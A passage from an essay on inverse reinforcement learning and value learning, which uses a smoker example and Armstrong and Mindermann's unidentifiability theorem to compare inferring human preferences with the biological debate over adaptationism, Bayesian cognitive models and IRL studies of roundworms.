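Suppose the smoker buys cigarettes on 90% of mornings, and the learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Her odds of buying are 0.9/0.1 = 9. Under the formula, these odds equal the exponential of the difference in value between buying and not buying, so the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. The learner can recover only this difference, not the value of either option. The scale is also arbitrary, since assuming β = 0.1 would give a difference of 22 for the same mornings.

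The figure of 2.2 describes the values that enter her decision. These match what she really values only if her planner doesn't distort them. The table builds on the earlier example, in which a cigarette gives her 3 units of pleasure, and shows three ways to arrive at 2.2.

| Explanation | Harm, as she values it | What her planner does | Advantage of buying in her decision | What a cigarette is worth to her |
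|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values smoking, plans well | −0.8 | Gives the harm full weight | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Values health, weak will | −8 | Gives the future a tenth of its weight | 2.2 | −5 |
| Values health, finds refusing hard | −8 | Gives the harm full weight, but refusing takes effort that costs 7.2 | 2.2 | −5, leaving aside the effort |

Suppose the learner starts with odds of three to one in favor of "values smoking, plans well" over "values health, weak will". It then observes her for 1,000 mornings, and she buys cigarettes on 900 of them. Both explanations give any particular record of this kind the same probability, 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at three to one, as they would after a million mornings.

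A different sort of choice might help. Suppose that on some evenings she can order a packet for the next morning. The woman who plans well still gains an advantage of 2.2 from ordering, so she orders on 90% of evenings. For the weak-willed woman, the pleasure and the harm are now both in the future, so she counts each at a tenth of its full value. Ordering is worth 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 to her, and she orders on only about 38% of evenings. If the observed rate were 38%, the learner would soon assign weak will the higher probability.

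But this works only because the learner considers a short list of planners. The list could also include a woman who values smoking at 2.2 and plans well in the mornings, but gets anxious about her health in the evenings and counts the harm at about 4.4 times its real weight. She also orders 38% of the time. On this account, her evening choices are the mistake, and an assistant that held her to them would make her worse off.

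### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that there is always another planner of this sort. They treat a planner as a function that maps a reward function to a policy, so a pair (*p*, *R*) fits a person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the learner knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Their theorem is that for any π and *R*, some *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π.

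To prove this, let *p*<sub>π</sub> be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. Then *p*<sub>π</sub>(*R*) = π for any *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann call this trivial, but it means that a learner with no assumptions about planners can't rule out any reward function.

Nobody would take *p*<sub>π</sub> seriously as a description of a person. It is part of one of three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, all of which fit every policy:

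- (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), in which the reward function gives zero to everything. The smoker wants nothing at all, and her behaviour just happens.
- (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>), in which *R*<sub>π</sub> gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to anything else, and the greedy planner *p*<sub>g</sub> takes the action with the highest immediate reward. That action is always the one she takes, so she is perfectly rational and wants exactly the life she has, relapses included.
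- (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>), in which she gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does and does it without fail.

Assuming that the smoker is a Boltzmann planner doesn't rule out the explanation that she wants whatever she does. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the smoker, this gives ln 0.9 ≈ −0.1 for buying and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 for not buying, which differ by 2.2 as before. This reward function can differ greatly from the true one when her choices affect what happens later.

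Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to turn any sensible explanation of behaviour into its opposite. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats a reward function the way *p* would treat its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If −*p* is given the reversed reward function −*R*, the two minus signs cancel, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, and the reversed pair fits whenever the original does. In a single Boltzmann choice, negating the planner changes the sign of β, so the person it describes picks worse options more often than better ones. If the original pair describes a woman who values her health but gives in to cigarettes, the reversed pair describes one who wants to be ill but repeatedly smokes less than that goal requires.

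Other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which options are better. More observation can resolve some of the others. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a reward function can be recovered up to a constant if the learner sees the same agent in two environments that work differently enough. The proof assumes the planner is known. When it isn't, new environments don't help, because even a learner that knew what the person would do in every environment would still have the same set of explanations to choose from.

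### Why simplicity does not help

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that follows up Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but the choice hardly matters in physics, because an engineer could use either. It matters much more with preferences, because two reward functions can predict the same behaviour, yet an AI that maximized one might do something terrible by the standards of the other. A commenter on the post gives the example of an AI that decides that people really want heroin and are making a mistake by avoiding it, because those who try it go on to seek it out.

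One might hope that the explanations we find absurd are also the complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity and written *K*.

Take any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the policy. Running *p* on *R* produces π, so a program that describes the pair needs only a short extra instruction to produce the policy. Once a program has the policy, it needs only another short instruction to produce a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward function and do this" or "reward whatever this policy does". Call the total length of the extra instructions *c*. Then

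*K*(*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

for every pair that fits, including the simplest. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

A program can also reverse any pair by inserting two minus signs, so *K*(−*p*, −*R*) is within *c* of *K*(*p*, *R*). Looking for the worst action takes as much code as looking for the best one. So even if some other rule excluded the degenerate pairs, choosing the simplest pair would still not reveal whether a person wants something or its opposite.

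Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the explanation we would accept is probably much more complicated than the degenerate ones. A good account of a person has to include the size and shape of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to capture that difference and thousands of others. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people have changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. A policy by itself doesn't determine which of these judgements to use, so the judgements are extra information.

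The weak point is that *K* depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of a person is the single symbol 0 and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that *c* be small, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But designing such a language requires already knowing the correct explanation, so this objection doesn't provide a way to find out what anyone wants.

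### What a wrong guess could cost

An AI that doesn't know what someone wants might try to act cautiously, so that it does reasonably well whatever the answer is. A theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits how well this can work. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy available. They proved that if every reward function is possible, then whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

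max<sub>*R*</sub> Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ max<sub>π′, *R*</sub> Reg(π′, *R*)

Here π is the AI's policy. Everitt and colleagues wrote about AI systems whose reward signals might be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to reward functions inferred from human behaviour. The proof pairs each reward function *R* with its mirror image, which is −*R* in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where rewards lie between −1 and 1.

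Suppose that under *R* the best policy has value *M*, the worst has value *m*, and the AI's policy has value *V*. The AI's regret under *R* is *M* − *V*. Under −*R* every value changes sign, so the best value is −*m*, the AI gets −*V*, and its regret is *V* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is half of that or more. Since *M* − *m* is also the largest regret any policy could have under *R*, choosing the *R* that maximizes *M* − *m* gives the theorem.

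For example, an assistant has to decide whether to order the smoker a packet of cigarettes, which is worth either 2.2 or −2.2 to her. Ordering and not ordering each risk a regret of 2.2. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1.1 in either case. This is half the worst possible regret and the best guarantee available, however long the assistant has watched her.

The theorem describes the worst case and includes reward functions that no human has ever had. An assistant that could assume people rarely want to be ill would do much better. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if any error is possible, what the AI observes has no connection with the truth. They take it as a reason to specify precisely how the two are connected.

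Armstrong and Mindermann draw a similar conclusion. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Methods that try to learn the planner from data also need some such assumption. Two proposals for finding one are relevant to the comparison with biology.

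### Biases that once made sense

One proposal builds on the possibility that human biases were resource-rational in ancestral environments. A learner could work out which planner would have served people's ancestors best and assume that people still have something like it.

This would supply the term that the theorem shows to be missing, a prior over planners. Without one, a learner can't calculate how likely a policy is given a reward function, because

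P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*),

with the sum running over all planners, and P(*p*) is undefined. For the smoker, the result looks attractive. Suppose that in ancestral conditions a promised benefit had only a one in ten chance of arriving, because food rotted, rivals stole it or the person died first. It would then have made sense to count future benefits at a tenth. A learner that knew this would expect such a planner, see that it was giving the harm from smoking too little weight, and conclude that she values her health at −8 and not −0.8.

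Armstrong and Mindermann object that the proposal is difficult in practice and that it has to assume human goals match evolution's. The practical difficulty is clear, since the learner would need to know what ancestral environments were like and which computations ancestral brains could perform. It is less obvious why the proposal needs the assumption about goals, because it is supposed to be about planners.

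Selection acts on what organisms do, which depends on their planner and their reward function together. Two ancestors, for example, might be able to dig up roots now, with effort worth 1, to have food in the winter. One values the winter food at 5 and gives the future its full weight. The other values it at 50 but gives the future a tenth of its full weight. Digging has a net value of 4 to both, so they dig equally often and leave the same number of descendants. A biologist who proved that their digging was optimal still couldn't tell which planner each of them had. Similarly, in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, a taste for food makes up for errors in judging what food is good for.

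The learner therefore has to assume a reward function before it can infer a planner from ancestral optimality. The natural candidate is fitness, or whatever contributed to it. If winter food added 5 units to an ancestor's fitness and the learner assumes that she valued it at 5, it can conclude that she gave the future its full weight. But this assumes that people value things by how much they add to fitness, which is badly wrong for the couple who use contraception. The learner could more plausibly assume only that people want the kinds of things that used to help them reproduce, such as food and company. But it also needs to know how strongly they want each one, and Samuelson and Swinkels' model gives a reason to expect that the strength of a want won't match its importance to fitness.

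Research on ancestral conditions could still help a learner predict patterns of choice. If people's ancestors lived with great uncertainty about the future, people are more likely to discount the future steeply, and experiments can check whether they do. But someone who does might be making a mistake, or might really care less about what happens to her later, and the history of the habit is the same in both cases.

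### Limited thinking as the missing assumption

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a reply that doesn't depend on the distant past. They suggest a learner should assume people are resource-rational now, and build this in as a prior over how much computation people do and how complex their mental representations are. They write that such a prior "may avoid" the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. It would also allow for mistakes when people have little time to think, and give more weight to decisions they make after longer deliberation.

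Limits on thinking aren't enough by themselves to identify a person's preferences. A planner that searches for the worst action needs the same time and memory as one that searches for the best, so a prior that penalizes computation treats a reward function and its reverse alike. The greedy planner in one of the degenerate pairs needs especially little computation, since it never looks more than one step ahead.

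Assuming that people are rational within their limits rules out more explanations. If a person uses her limited thinking to get more of what she wants, she is not a planner that seeks the worst outcome or ignores her wants. This removes two of the degenerate pairs and the reversed version of every sensible explanation. But nobody could learn this assumption from her behaviour, which fits the reversed explanation equally well, so the assumption is normative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend resource rationality partly for its "normative appeal", as a way of making sense of people as rational creatures. Their reply is better understood as proposing the missing assumption than as showing that none is needed.

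It also fails to rule out the pair in which the smoker wants to do exactly what she does. In that pair, she is fully rational and hardly needs to think. To exclude it, the learner has to restrict reward functions as well, for example by assuming that people's wants concern a moderate number of familiar things such as health, taste and company. A general preference for short descriptions won't exclude the pair, because its description is among the shortest, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

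The method can work with enough assumptions. Zhu and colleagues simulated people with imperfect memories in a T-shaped maze, where each had to look at an object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. Using fewer than 100 observed steps, their program accurately estimated how quickly each simulated person forgot. But the researchers had built in how the maze worked and what form the forgetting took, and the program estimated only the memory limit, not the person's goal. This is good evidence that a program can infer a planner's settings when the type of planner is already known. Inferring an unknown goal together with an unknown kind of limit is harder.

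A modeller of real people can also make almost any habit look like a sensible compromise by choosing how much utility mental effort takes away. In the table above, the smoker who finds refusing hard is resource-rational only because the effort of refusing lowers her utility by 7.2, a number chosen to produce the right behaviour. This effort enters the same utility function as the things she wants, so the learner has to decide whether her difficulty in refusing is an obstacle to her goals or a sign of how much she likes smoking. If it is an obstacle, an assistant that made refusing effortless would leave her better off by 5 every time she would otherwise have smoked. If she simply likes smoking, keeping her from a cigarette leaves her worse off by 2.2.

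## The dispute over adaptationism and what it says about reading goals from design

A modeller can make a smoker's habit look sensible by setting the effort of refusing a cigarette at 7.2, and nothing in the smoker's behaviour could rule that number out. Gould and Lewontin (1979) objected to a similar move in biology long before anyone tried it on human values. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, they attacked the habit of treating natural selection as so powerful that nearly every feature of an organism must be the best available design for something. In answering them, biologists and philosophers had to work out what it takes to show that a trait was optimized for a purpose, and much of what they concluded also applies to human goals.

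### Mosaics and meat

The paper opens with the dome of St Mark's in Venice. The dome rests on rounded arches, which leave four tapering triangular spaces called spandrels. Any dome on rounded arches leaves these spaces, and the artists made use of them. Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist sitting above a man who pours water from a pitcher and represents one of the four biblical rivers. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the architect made the spaces to hold them.

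Another of the paper's examples is closer to value learning. The anthropologist Michael Harner proposed in 1977 that Aztec human sacrifice arose as a solution to a shortage of meat, because people often ate the victims' limbs. Gould and Lewontin preferred Marshall Sahlins's view that sacrifice was part of a whole system of religion, rank and tribute, which produced a growing number of bodies that some people then used. Sacrifice was a very inefficient way to get protein, since only high-status people, who already had enough to eat, ate the meat, and most of each body was wasted.

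A preference learner with a record of sacrifices and meals could easily conclude, as Harner did, that the Aztecs sacrificed people for meat. It would then have to treat everything they said about their gods as rationalization, and it would predict that the sacrifices would stop once other meat was plentiful. That prediction could help distinguish Harner's account from the religious one, but a record of what the Aztecs did in the conditions they actually faced might fit both.

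### Choosing traits, excusing flaws and replacing stories

According to Gould and Lewontin, adaptationist studies begin by splitting an organism into traits and explaining each as the best design for its job. They warn, for example, that asking what the human chin is for assumes that it evolved as a separate trait, when it results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw.

The designer of an IRL system does something similar when choosing the features of a reward function. Many methods treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as an option's price and the time it takes, and learn only the weights. If the features for the smoker are nicotine, money and health, the system can attribute her walk to the kiosk only to those three, even if she goes partly to get out of the office. If the designer adds "a cigarette after coffee" as a separate feature, the system will probably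 learn a positive weight for it, which implies that she specifically wants that cigarette when she may only be smoking it out of habit.

When a part turns out to be badly designed, adaptationists next argue that it is a compromise because improving it would have made some other part worse. Gould and Lewontin compare this to the reasoning of Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide*, who says syphilis is indispensable because Europe would have no chocolate without Columbus's voyage, which also brought the disease. Resource-rational models explain human error in much the same way, as the result of saving time or thought. Some errors surely are, but a modeller who explains every error this way never considers that a bias might just be a defect.

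If an adaptive explanation fails altogether, another takes its place. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later decided that the edges kept out large particles. Researchers first explained the shape of Inuit faces as a defence against cold, and later as a way of withstanding heavy chewing. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanations might all be right, but objected that the failure of the old ones hadn't made anyone wonder whether the features had a function at all.

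A modeller can rescue a reward function in the same way. Suppose the learner predicts that the smoker will buy cigarettes every day, but she never buys them on Saturdays. The modeller adds a term for enjoying cigarettes at work. When she smokes on one Saturday in June, the modeller adds another for smoking outdoors in good weather. With enough terms, the model becomes the degenerate explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which she wants exactly what she does. Testing the model on days that weren't used to fit it would expose some of the invented terms, because they would predict badly, but it wouldn't expose a term that predicts well and describes a compulsion as a want.

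### The stuffed bluebird

Gould and Lewontin's most detailed case is an experiment on mountain bluebirds that David Barash published in 1976. While the male was away foraging, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nest. He then counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the dummy and to his mate. He did this at two nests on three occasions ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. On the first occasion, the males were very aggressive towards the dummy and fairly aggressive towards their mates. Aggression towards the dummy then declined steadily, and aggression towards the mates fell almost to zero.

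Barash reasoned that a rival near the nest threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid, so males should be more sensitive to intruders then. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognized the dummy when they saw it again. They suggested an easy test, showing a male the dummy for the first time after his mate had laid.

This is a small example of the problem of inferring preferences. On Barash's account, the males' priorities changed between visits, while on the other, the males learned something and their priorities stayed the same. Evans and colleagues faced the same choice with Beth's detour, since she might have wanted to avoid doughnuts or had a false belief about the noodle shop. More visits with the same dummy in the same order wouldn't have helped Barash tell which account was right, but changing the order would have.

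Morton and colleagues repeated the study in 1978 with the closely related eastern bluebird, and added a stuffed female. The males never attacked their mates, but the females attacked the stuffed female so violently that one of them flew off with its head. The team then suggested that replacement mates might be scarce in their species and common in Barash's, so only Barash's males could safely be possessive. Both results would then fit evolutionary theory, they wrote, "as we presume any careful study would". Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it can't fail under careful study.

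The scarcity of mates is a reasonable idea, and someone could test it by counting unmated females in both species. Morton and colleagues' only mistake was to treat it as though it had already rescued the theory.

### Replies from the defenders

Gould and Lewontin also retell a story about the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who visited Francis Galton's laboratory to have his fingerprints taken. Spencer said Galton should first work out the purpose of the ridges, and explained at length that they protected the delicate sweat gland openings in the valleys between them. Galton answered that the argument was "beautiful and deserved to be true", but that the openings run along the tops of the ridges.

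The anecdote makes Spencer look foolish, but it also shows how quickly a fact can refute an adaptive story. *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (Queller 1995), a parody of Gould and Lewontin's style by a biologist who studies social insects, defends adaptationism in roughly this way. Queller admits that in the 1970s researchers on the evolution of social behaviour produced hypotheses faster than evidence. He compares this to a gold rush, in which prospectors stake their claims first and have the nuggets tested later, and he thinks many of the hypotheses turned out to be right. He also notes that many papers citing Gould and Lewontin mention the non-adaptive alternatives, explain why these don't work in the case at hand, and settle on an adaptive explanation. That could mean that adaptive explanations tend to survive a fair comparison, or that authors have learned to mention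 the alternatives but otherwise work as they did before.

Orzack and Sober (1994) point out in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* that non-adaptive stories are also easy to invent. Likewise, saying of the smoker "it's just a habit" takes no more evidence than saying "she must like it", and a learner that used this explanation freely could dismiss anything she did as habit.

In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, Dennett compared Gould and Lewontin's arguments to those of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who refused to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. People can always invent a desire to fit an action, just as they can invent a function to fit an organ. Dennett thought rival ways of thinking had similar pitfalls, and most people would agree with him that this is no reason to stop talking about desires. But the comparison doesn't help a value learner much, because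 people who attribute desires to each other rely on much shared background that the learner lacks.

John Maynard Smith, who did much to bring game theory into biology, defended optimality models in more modest terms. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, reports that Maynard Smith always held that these models can be useful even if nature doesn't optimize, though he accepted that they would be useless if organisms weren't well adapted. For example, a biologist can calculate the best way for a bird to gather food, see where the bird's behavior differs, and so discover a limit on the bird that the calculation left out. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, likewise says that biologists seldom use such models to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait, and often claim only that the model represents selection's role correctly.

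This defence is good in biology because the biologist can hold the objective fixed while revising the limits. A model that assumes the bird maximizes food per hour makes a definite prediction, which the bird can fall short of. An IRL learner doesn't hold the objective fixed. When the smoker falls short of maximizing her health, the learner can lower the weight on health until the shortfall disappears, so it never finds the limit that caused the shortfall.

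According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker also expected organisms to end up close to the best design because mutation keeps supplying new variants, so genetic obstacles tend to disappear over evolutionary time. How often this happens depends on whether the right mutations turn up while the environment stays stable. People similarly correct their mistakes over time if the consequences arrive soon enough to learn from. Someone who keeps burning her toast will turn the dial down within a week, but lung disease takes decades to appear, so there is much less reason to think that a smoker's planner has improved with practice.

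### Three kinds of adaptationism, and which one a learner needs

Godfrey-Smith argues that the dispute lasted so long partly because people were defending three different claims under one name:

- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and faces so few constraints, that biologists can largely predict and explain how organisms evolve from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing in biology to explain, and that selection explains it.
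- Methodological adaptationism holds that looking for good design is the best way to begin studying an organism, whatever the answer turns out to be.

None of these implies another. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Richard Dawkins, for example, accepts explanatory adaptationism but not always the empirical kind. If random change accounts for 99% of molecular evolution, Dawkins can reply that selection accounts for the 1% that matters. Someone could also believe that selection is very powerful but still think researchers should rule out other explanations first, to guard against wishful thinking.

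Each claim has a counterpart about people. The empirical one would be that a person's goals are enough to predict and explain most of what she does. The explanatory one would be that her goals are the important thing to find out, even if habit and accident produce most of her behaviour. The methodological one would be that a learner should start by looking for a goal behind each action and consider other causes when that fails.

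A value learner can accept the explanatory claim fairly easily. In biology, critics can object that apparent design merely happens to interest some people, and Godfrey-Smith concludes that the claim's roots are more philosophical than biological. An assistant meant to help the smoker has reason to care what she wants, because it can't help her otherwise. But this doesn't show how much of her behaviour her goals explain.

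Standard IRL also relies on the empirical claim, because it treats any regularity in a person's behaviour as serving a goal. Gould and Lewontin attacked this part of adaptationism most directly. A learner could instead assume that only some of a person's behaviour expresses her goals, but it would then need a way to tell which.

The methodological claim allows the learner to be wrong at first, so it is a safe compromise only if the learner notices when it is wrong. One argument for the method in biology is that departures from the best design are clues to other influences. As the bird example shows, this works only if the researcher doesn't adjust the objective to fit the behaviour. If the objective can be adjusted, a learner that starts by looking for goals will always find some, and will have no reason to look for anything else.

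In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, the philosopher Rose Novick accepts that the three kinds are logically independent but argues that people must rely on explanatory adaptationism to justify the other two in a form strong enough to exclude rival views. The argument depends on an ambiguity in the question of why a trait evolved. The question can be why the trait evolved rather than the other variants that were available, which selection may well explain. It can also be why the trait evolved rather than a variant that never appeared, perhaps because the way embryos develop makes that variant impossible. Selection can't explain this, because it acts only on variants that exist.

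So a biologist who says selection fully explains the trait has to treat the question about missing variants as less important. In Novick's view, this is a judgement about which questions matter, and no experiment could establish it. The narrower claim about available variants may be true, but people who study development can accept it too. Novick finds the same move in Ernst Mayr's reply to Gould and Lewontin. Mayr said their alternatives all involved selection somewhere and were therefore legitimate forms of the adaptationist programme.

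IRL has the same ambiguity. A reward function might explain why the smoker bought cigarettes and not the chewing gum next to them, but it can't explain why she never thought of asking her doctor for nicotine patches. If the designer includes patches among her options anyway, the learner will conclude that she dislikes them, when she may never have thought of them. Novick's argument suggests that choosing the list of options is already a decision about what needs explaining, and the learner can't check that decision by fitting rewards.

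Novick would like biologists to give up adaptationism entirely, because no evidence supports the claim that any one question is central. This objection doesn't apply to an assistant, whose purpose does make one question central. It is more of a problem for proposals like Dearnaley's, which would take an account of human values from evolutionary psychology. Downes (2015) argues in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design* that evolutionary psychologists' adaptationism is closest to the explanatory kind, and that this makes it a poor organizing principle for research on human behaviour. A field that sets out to explain apparent design will mostly produce such explanations, so a value learner can infer little from their number about how much of human behaviour is designed.

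### Orzack and Sober's test

Orzack and Sober wanted to settle the empirical question by counting cases. For any trait, they distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

- Selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- Selection was an important cause of it.
- Selection is a sufficient explanation of it, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning that it does better than the alternatives available to that population.

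Selection can act on a gene without having much effect on how it evolves. Suppose one gene variant lowers fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of effective size *N*. If 2*Ns* is far below 1, chance affects the variant's frequency much more than selection does. With *N* = 1,000 and *s* = 0.00001, for instance, 2*Ns* is 0.02, and a biologist could predict the outcome just as well without considering selection. Even when selection is important, it may not be enough to produce the best outcome. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are healthier than people with two copies or none. But if two people with one copy have children, on average only half of the children will have exactly one copy, so selection can't give everyone the best combination.

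To test the strongest claim, a researcher first builds what Orzack and Sober call a censored model, which includes selection but leaves out other influences such as chance and mutation. If adding those influences wouldn't make the model's predictions significantly more accurate, selection is a sufficient explanation. The predictions have to match the actual numbers by a statistical standard, since getting the direction right shows only that selection was important. Without such a standard, biologists can judge the fit as they like. Two biologists reported that predictions about wasps' sex ratios held with "incredible precision", while another saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

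The researcher then has to check individuals. Suppose a model predicts that a population will dig new nests 60% of the time and take over old ones 40% of the time, and the population does so. Every animal might be mixing the two in the best proportion, or 60% of the animals might always dig while the rest never do. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second no individual behaves as the model predicts. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to measure the same animals repeatedly.

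After looking at hundreds of studies, Orzack and Sober found only two sets that met both requirements. One followed digger wasps. A female chooses about twelve times in her six-week life whether to dig a nest or enter another female's. In New Hampshire, the observed mix of choices closely matched the model's prediction and the females didn't differ significantly from one another, so Orzack and Sober judged the behaviour optimal. The same model failed in Michigan. The other set examined how females of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* adjust the proportion of sons they produce. It compared twelve strains, each bred from a single wild female. Selection had been important, because most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but it had not been sufficient, because they changed them by the wrong amounts and differed from one another.

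The digger wasp result may be weaker than it sounds. Over twelve decisions, a female who really digs 60% of the time will often look the same as one who digs half the time. Orzack and Sober warn that, for this reason, measuring too few animals favours the optimality model.

They proposed that biologists complete 40 or 50 such studies, perhaps within ten years, and suggested that adaptationism would be correct if 45 out of 50 found local optimality. Biologists haven't completed that many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists only papers from the original two sets, and *Optimality Explanations* observes that few biologists, if any, use optimality models for this purpose. So after decades of argument, biologists have very little direct evidence about how often selection alone is enough to explain a trait.

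The test itself has also drawn objections. Godfrey-Smith agrees with critics that a model based only on selection shouldn't be preferred just because it fits, since a model based only on chance might fit equally well. He would rather compare models of similar complexity. Novick adds that the test considers only outcomes. A population might have reached the best design only because chance first moved it to a worse one, and the censored model would still pass.

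The requirement to check individuals applies to training language models. Suppose 60% of the votes in a set of comparisons favour the shorter answer. With β fixed at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the shorter answer an advantage of ln 1.5, or about 0.4, and reproduces the votes exactly. Every voter may slightly prefer short answers, or 60% of voters may always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. In the second case, the fitted preference matches no voter's, and an assistant trained on it would disappoint nearly half of its users every time. The developer could distinguish the two cases by asking the same people more than once.

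We could also apply the first part of the test to a goals-only model of the smoker. If adding her habits, her moods and the sight of the kiosk didn't improve its predictions, that would support the model. But this result can't show which goals she has. The table in the previous section gave three explanations of her behaviour that all predict purchases on 90% of mornings, and in two of them smoking makes her worse off. The test works for wasps because biologists derive the prediction from reproductive success, which they can investigate separately from the behaviour they want to explain.

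### Just-so stories about the mind

Psychologists have had much the same argument. Bayesian models of perception and judgement treat people as combining prior knowledge with uncertain evidence almost optimally. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) objected that modellers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by adjusting three assumptions to fit their data: what people knew beforehand, how reliable they took the evidence to be, and what they stood to gain or lose. Bowers and Davis also argued that simpler theories often predict the data equally well, and that much about the mind reflects the brain's biology and history more than the task at hand.

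In a well-known study, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as a cake's total baking time given how long it had already been in the oven. Averaged over many people, the answers came close to the best predictions possible from the real statistics. But Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) showed that the group would do about as well if each person remembered only two examples and used a crude rule. The group's accuracy therefore doesn't show that any individual in it reasons near-perfectly.

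Griffiths and three other modellers replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012) that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what most Bayesian modelling is for. They argued that it is a framework for building models and, like other frameworks, should be judged by whether it leads to good research. They added that particular models within it make predictions that can turn out false, and that critics should compare these models with specific alternatives.

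This is a methodological defence, much like Maynard Smith's, and it seems fair for a research programme. The oven study, for instance, took its prior from real baking times, which left less room for adjustment than Bowers and Davis's complaint suggests. The complaint applies more strongly to a value learner, because nobody can look up the true value of a cigarette to the smoker as Griffiths and Tenenbaum could look up baking times. An assistant also has to act on its current model, whereas scientists can keep a productive framework while they replace failed models.

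### What a worm seems to want

Some biologists now infer objectives from behaviour with the same mathematics that value learners use. Movement researchers call this inverse optimal control, and look for the cost function that a person or animal seems to minimize. By 2011 they had proposed many cost functions for arm movements, most of which fit the data. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011), Bastien Berret and colleagues let people choose where on a target to put their hand, so that the proposed functions were more likely to predict different movements. A function that combined saving mechanical energy with keeping the joints' motion smooth reproduced the average movements best. The choice made people's behaviour more informative, as changing the order of visits would have done with the bluebirds.

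In *Identification of Animal Behavioral Strategies by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Shoichiro Yamaguchi, Honda Naoki and colleagues applied IRL to a whole animal, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. They kept worms at a constant temperature, some with food and some without, then tracked them on a surface that was warmer at one end. Fed worms move towards the temperature they grew up in, and starved worms avoid it. The researchers assumed that a worm balances the value of being in a given state against how far it must depart from its default movement. From the tracks, they inferred how much the worms valued different temperatures and rates of temperature change.

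Fed worms responded to both the temperature and how fast it was changing. The inferred values described one strategy for heading efficiently to a particular temperature and another for moving along paths of constant temperature. Starved worms used only the temperature to get away from where they had gone hungry.

Yamaguchi and colleagues checked this in several ways. Earlier researchers had often seen worms follow lines of constant temperature, and the method recovered this behaviour from the tracks. The experimenters could also partly control what the worms had reason to seek through feeding, and the inferred values changed in the expected direction. Finally, they applied the method to worms that lacked particular temperature-sensing neurons, to see which strategies depended on which cells. These checks make it likely that the method found real regularities in how the worms steer, and "behavioral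 strategies" is a sensible name for them.

The inferred reward for 20°C is weaker evidence about the worms' goals. Worms are usually thought to associate a temperature with the food they found there, so a fed worm that heads for 20°C is probably looking for food. The inferred reward would then combine a goal, finding food, with a belief that food is at 20°C. Someone who mistook the temperature for the goal might try to help the worm by keeping it at 20°C without food, and it would starve.

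## By-products mistaken for goals

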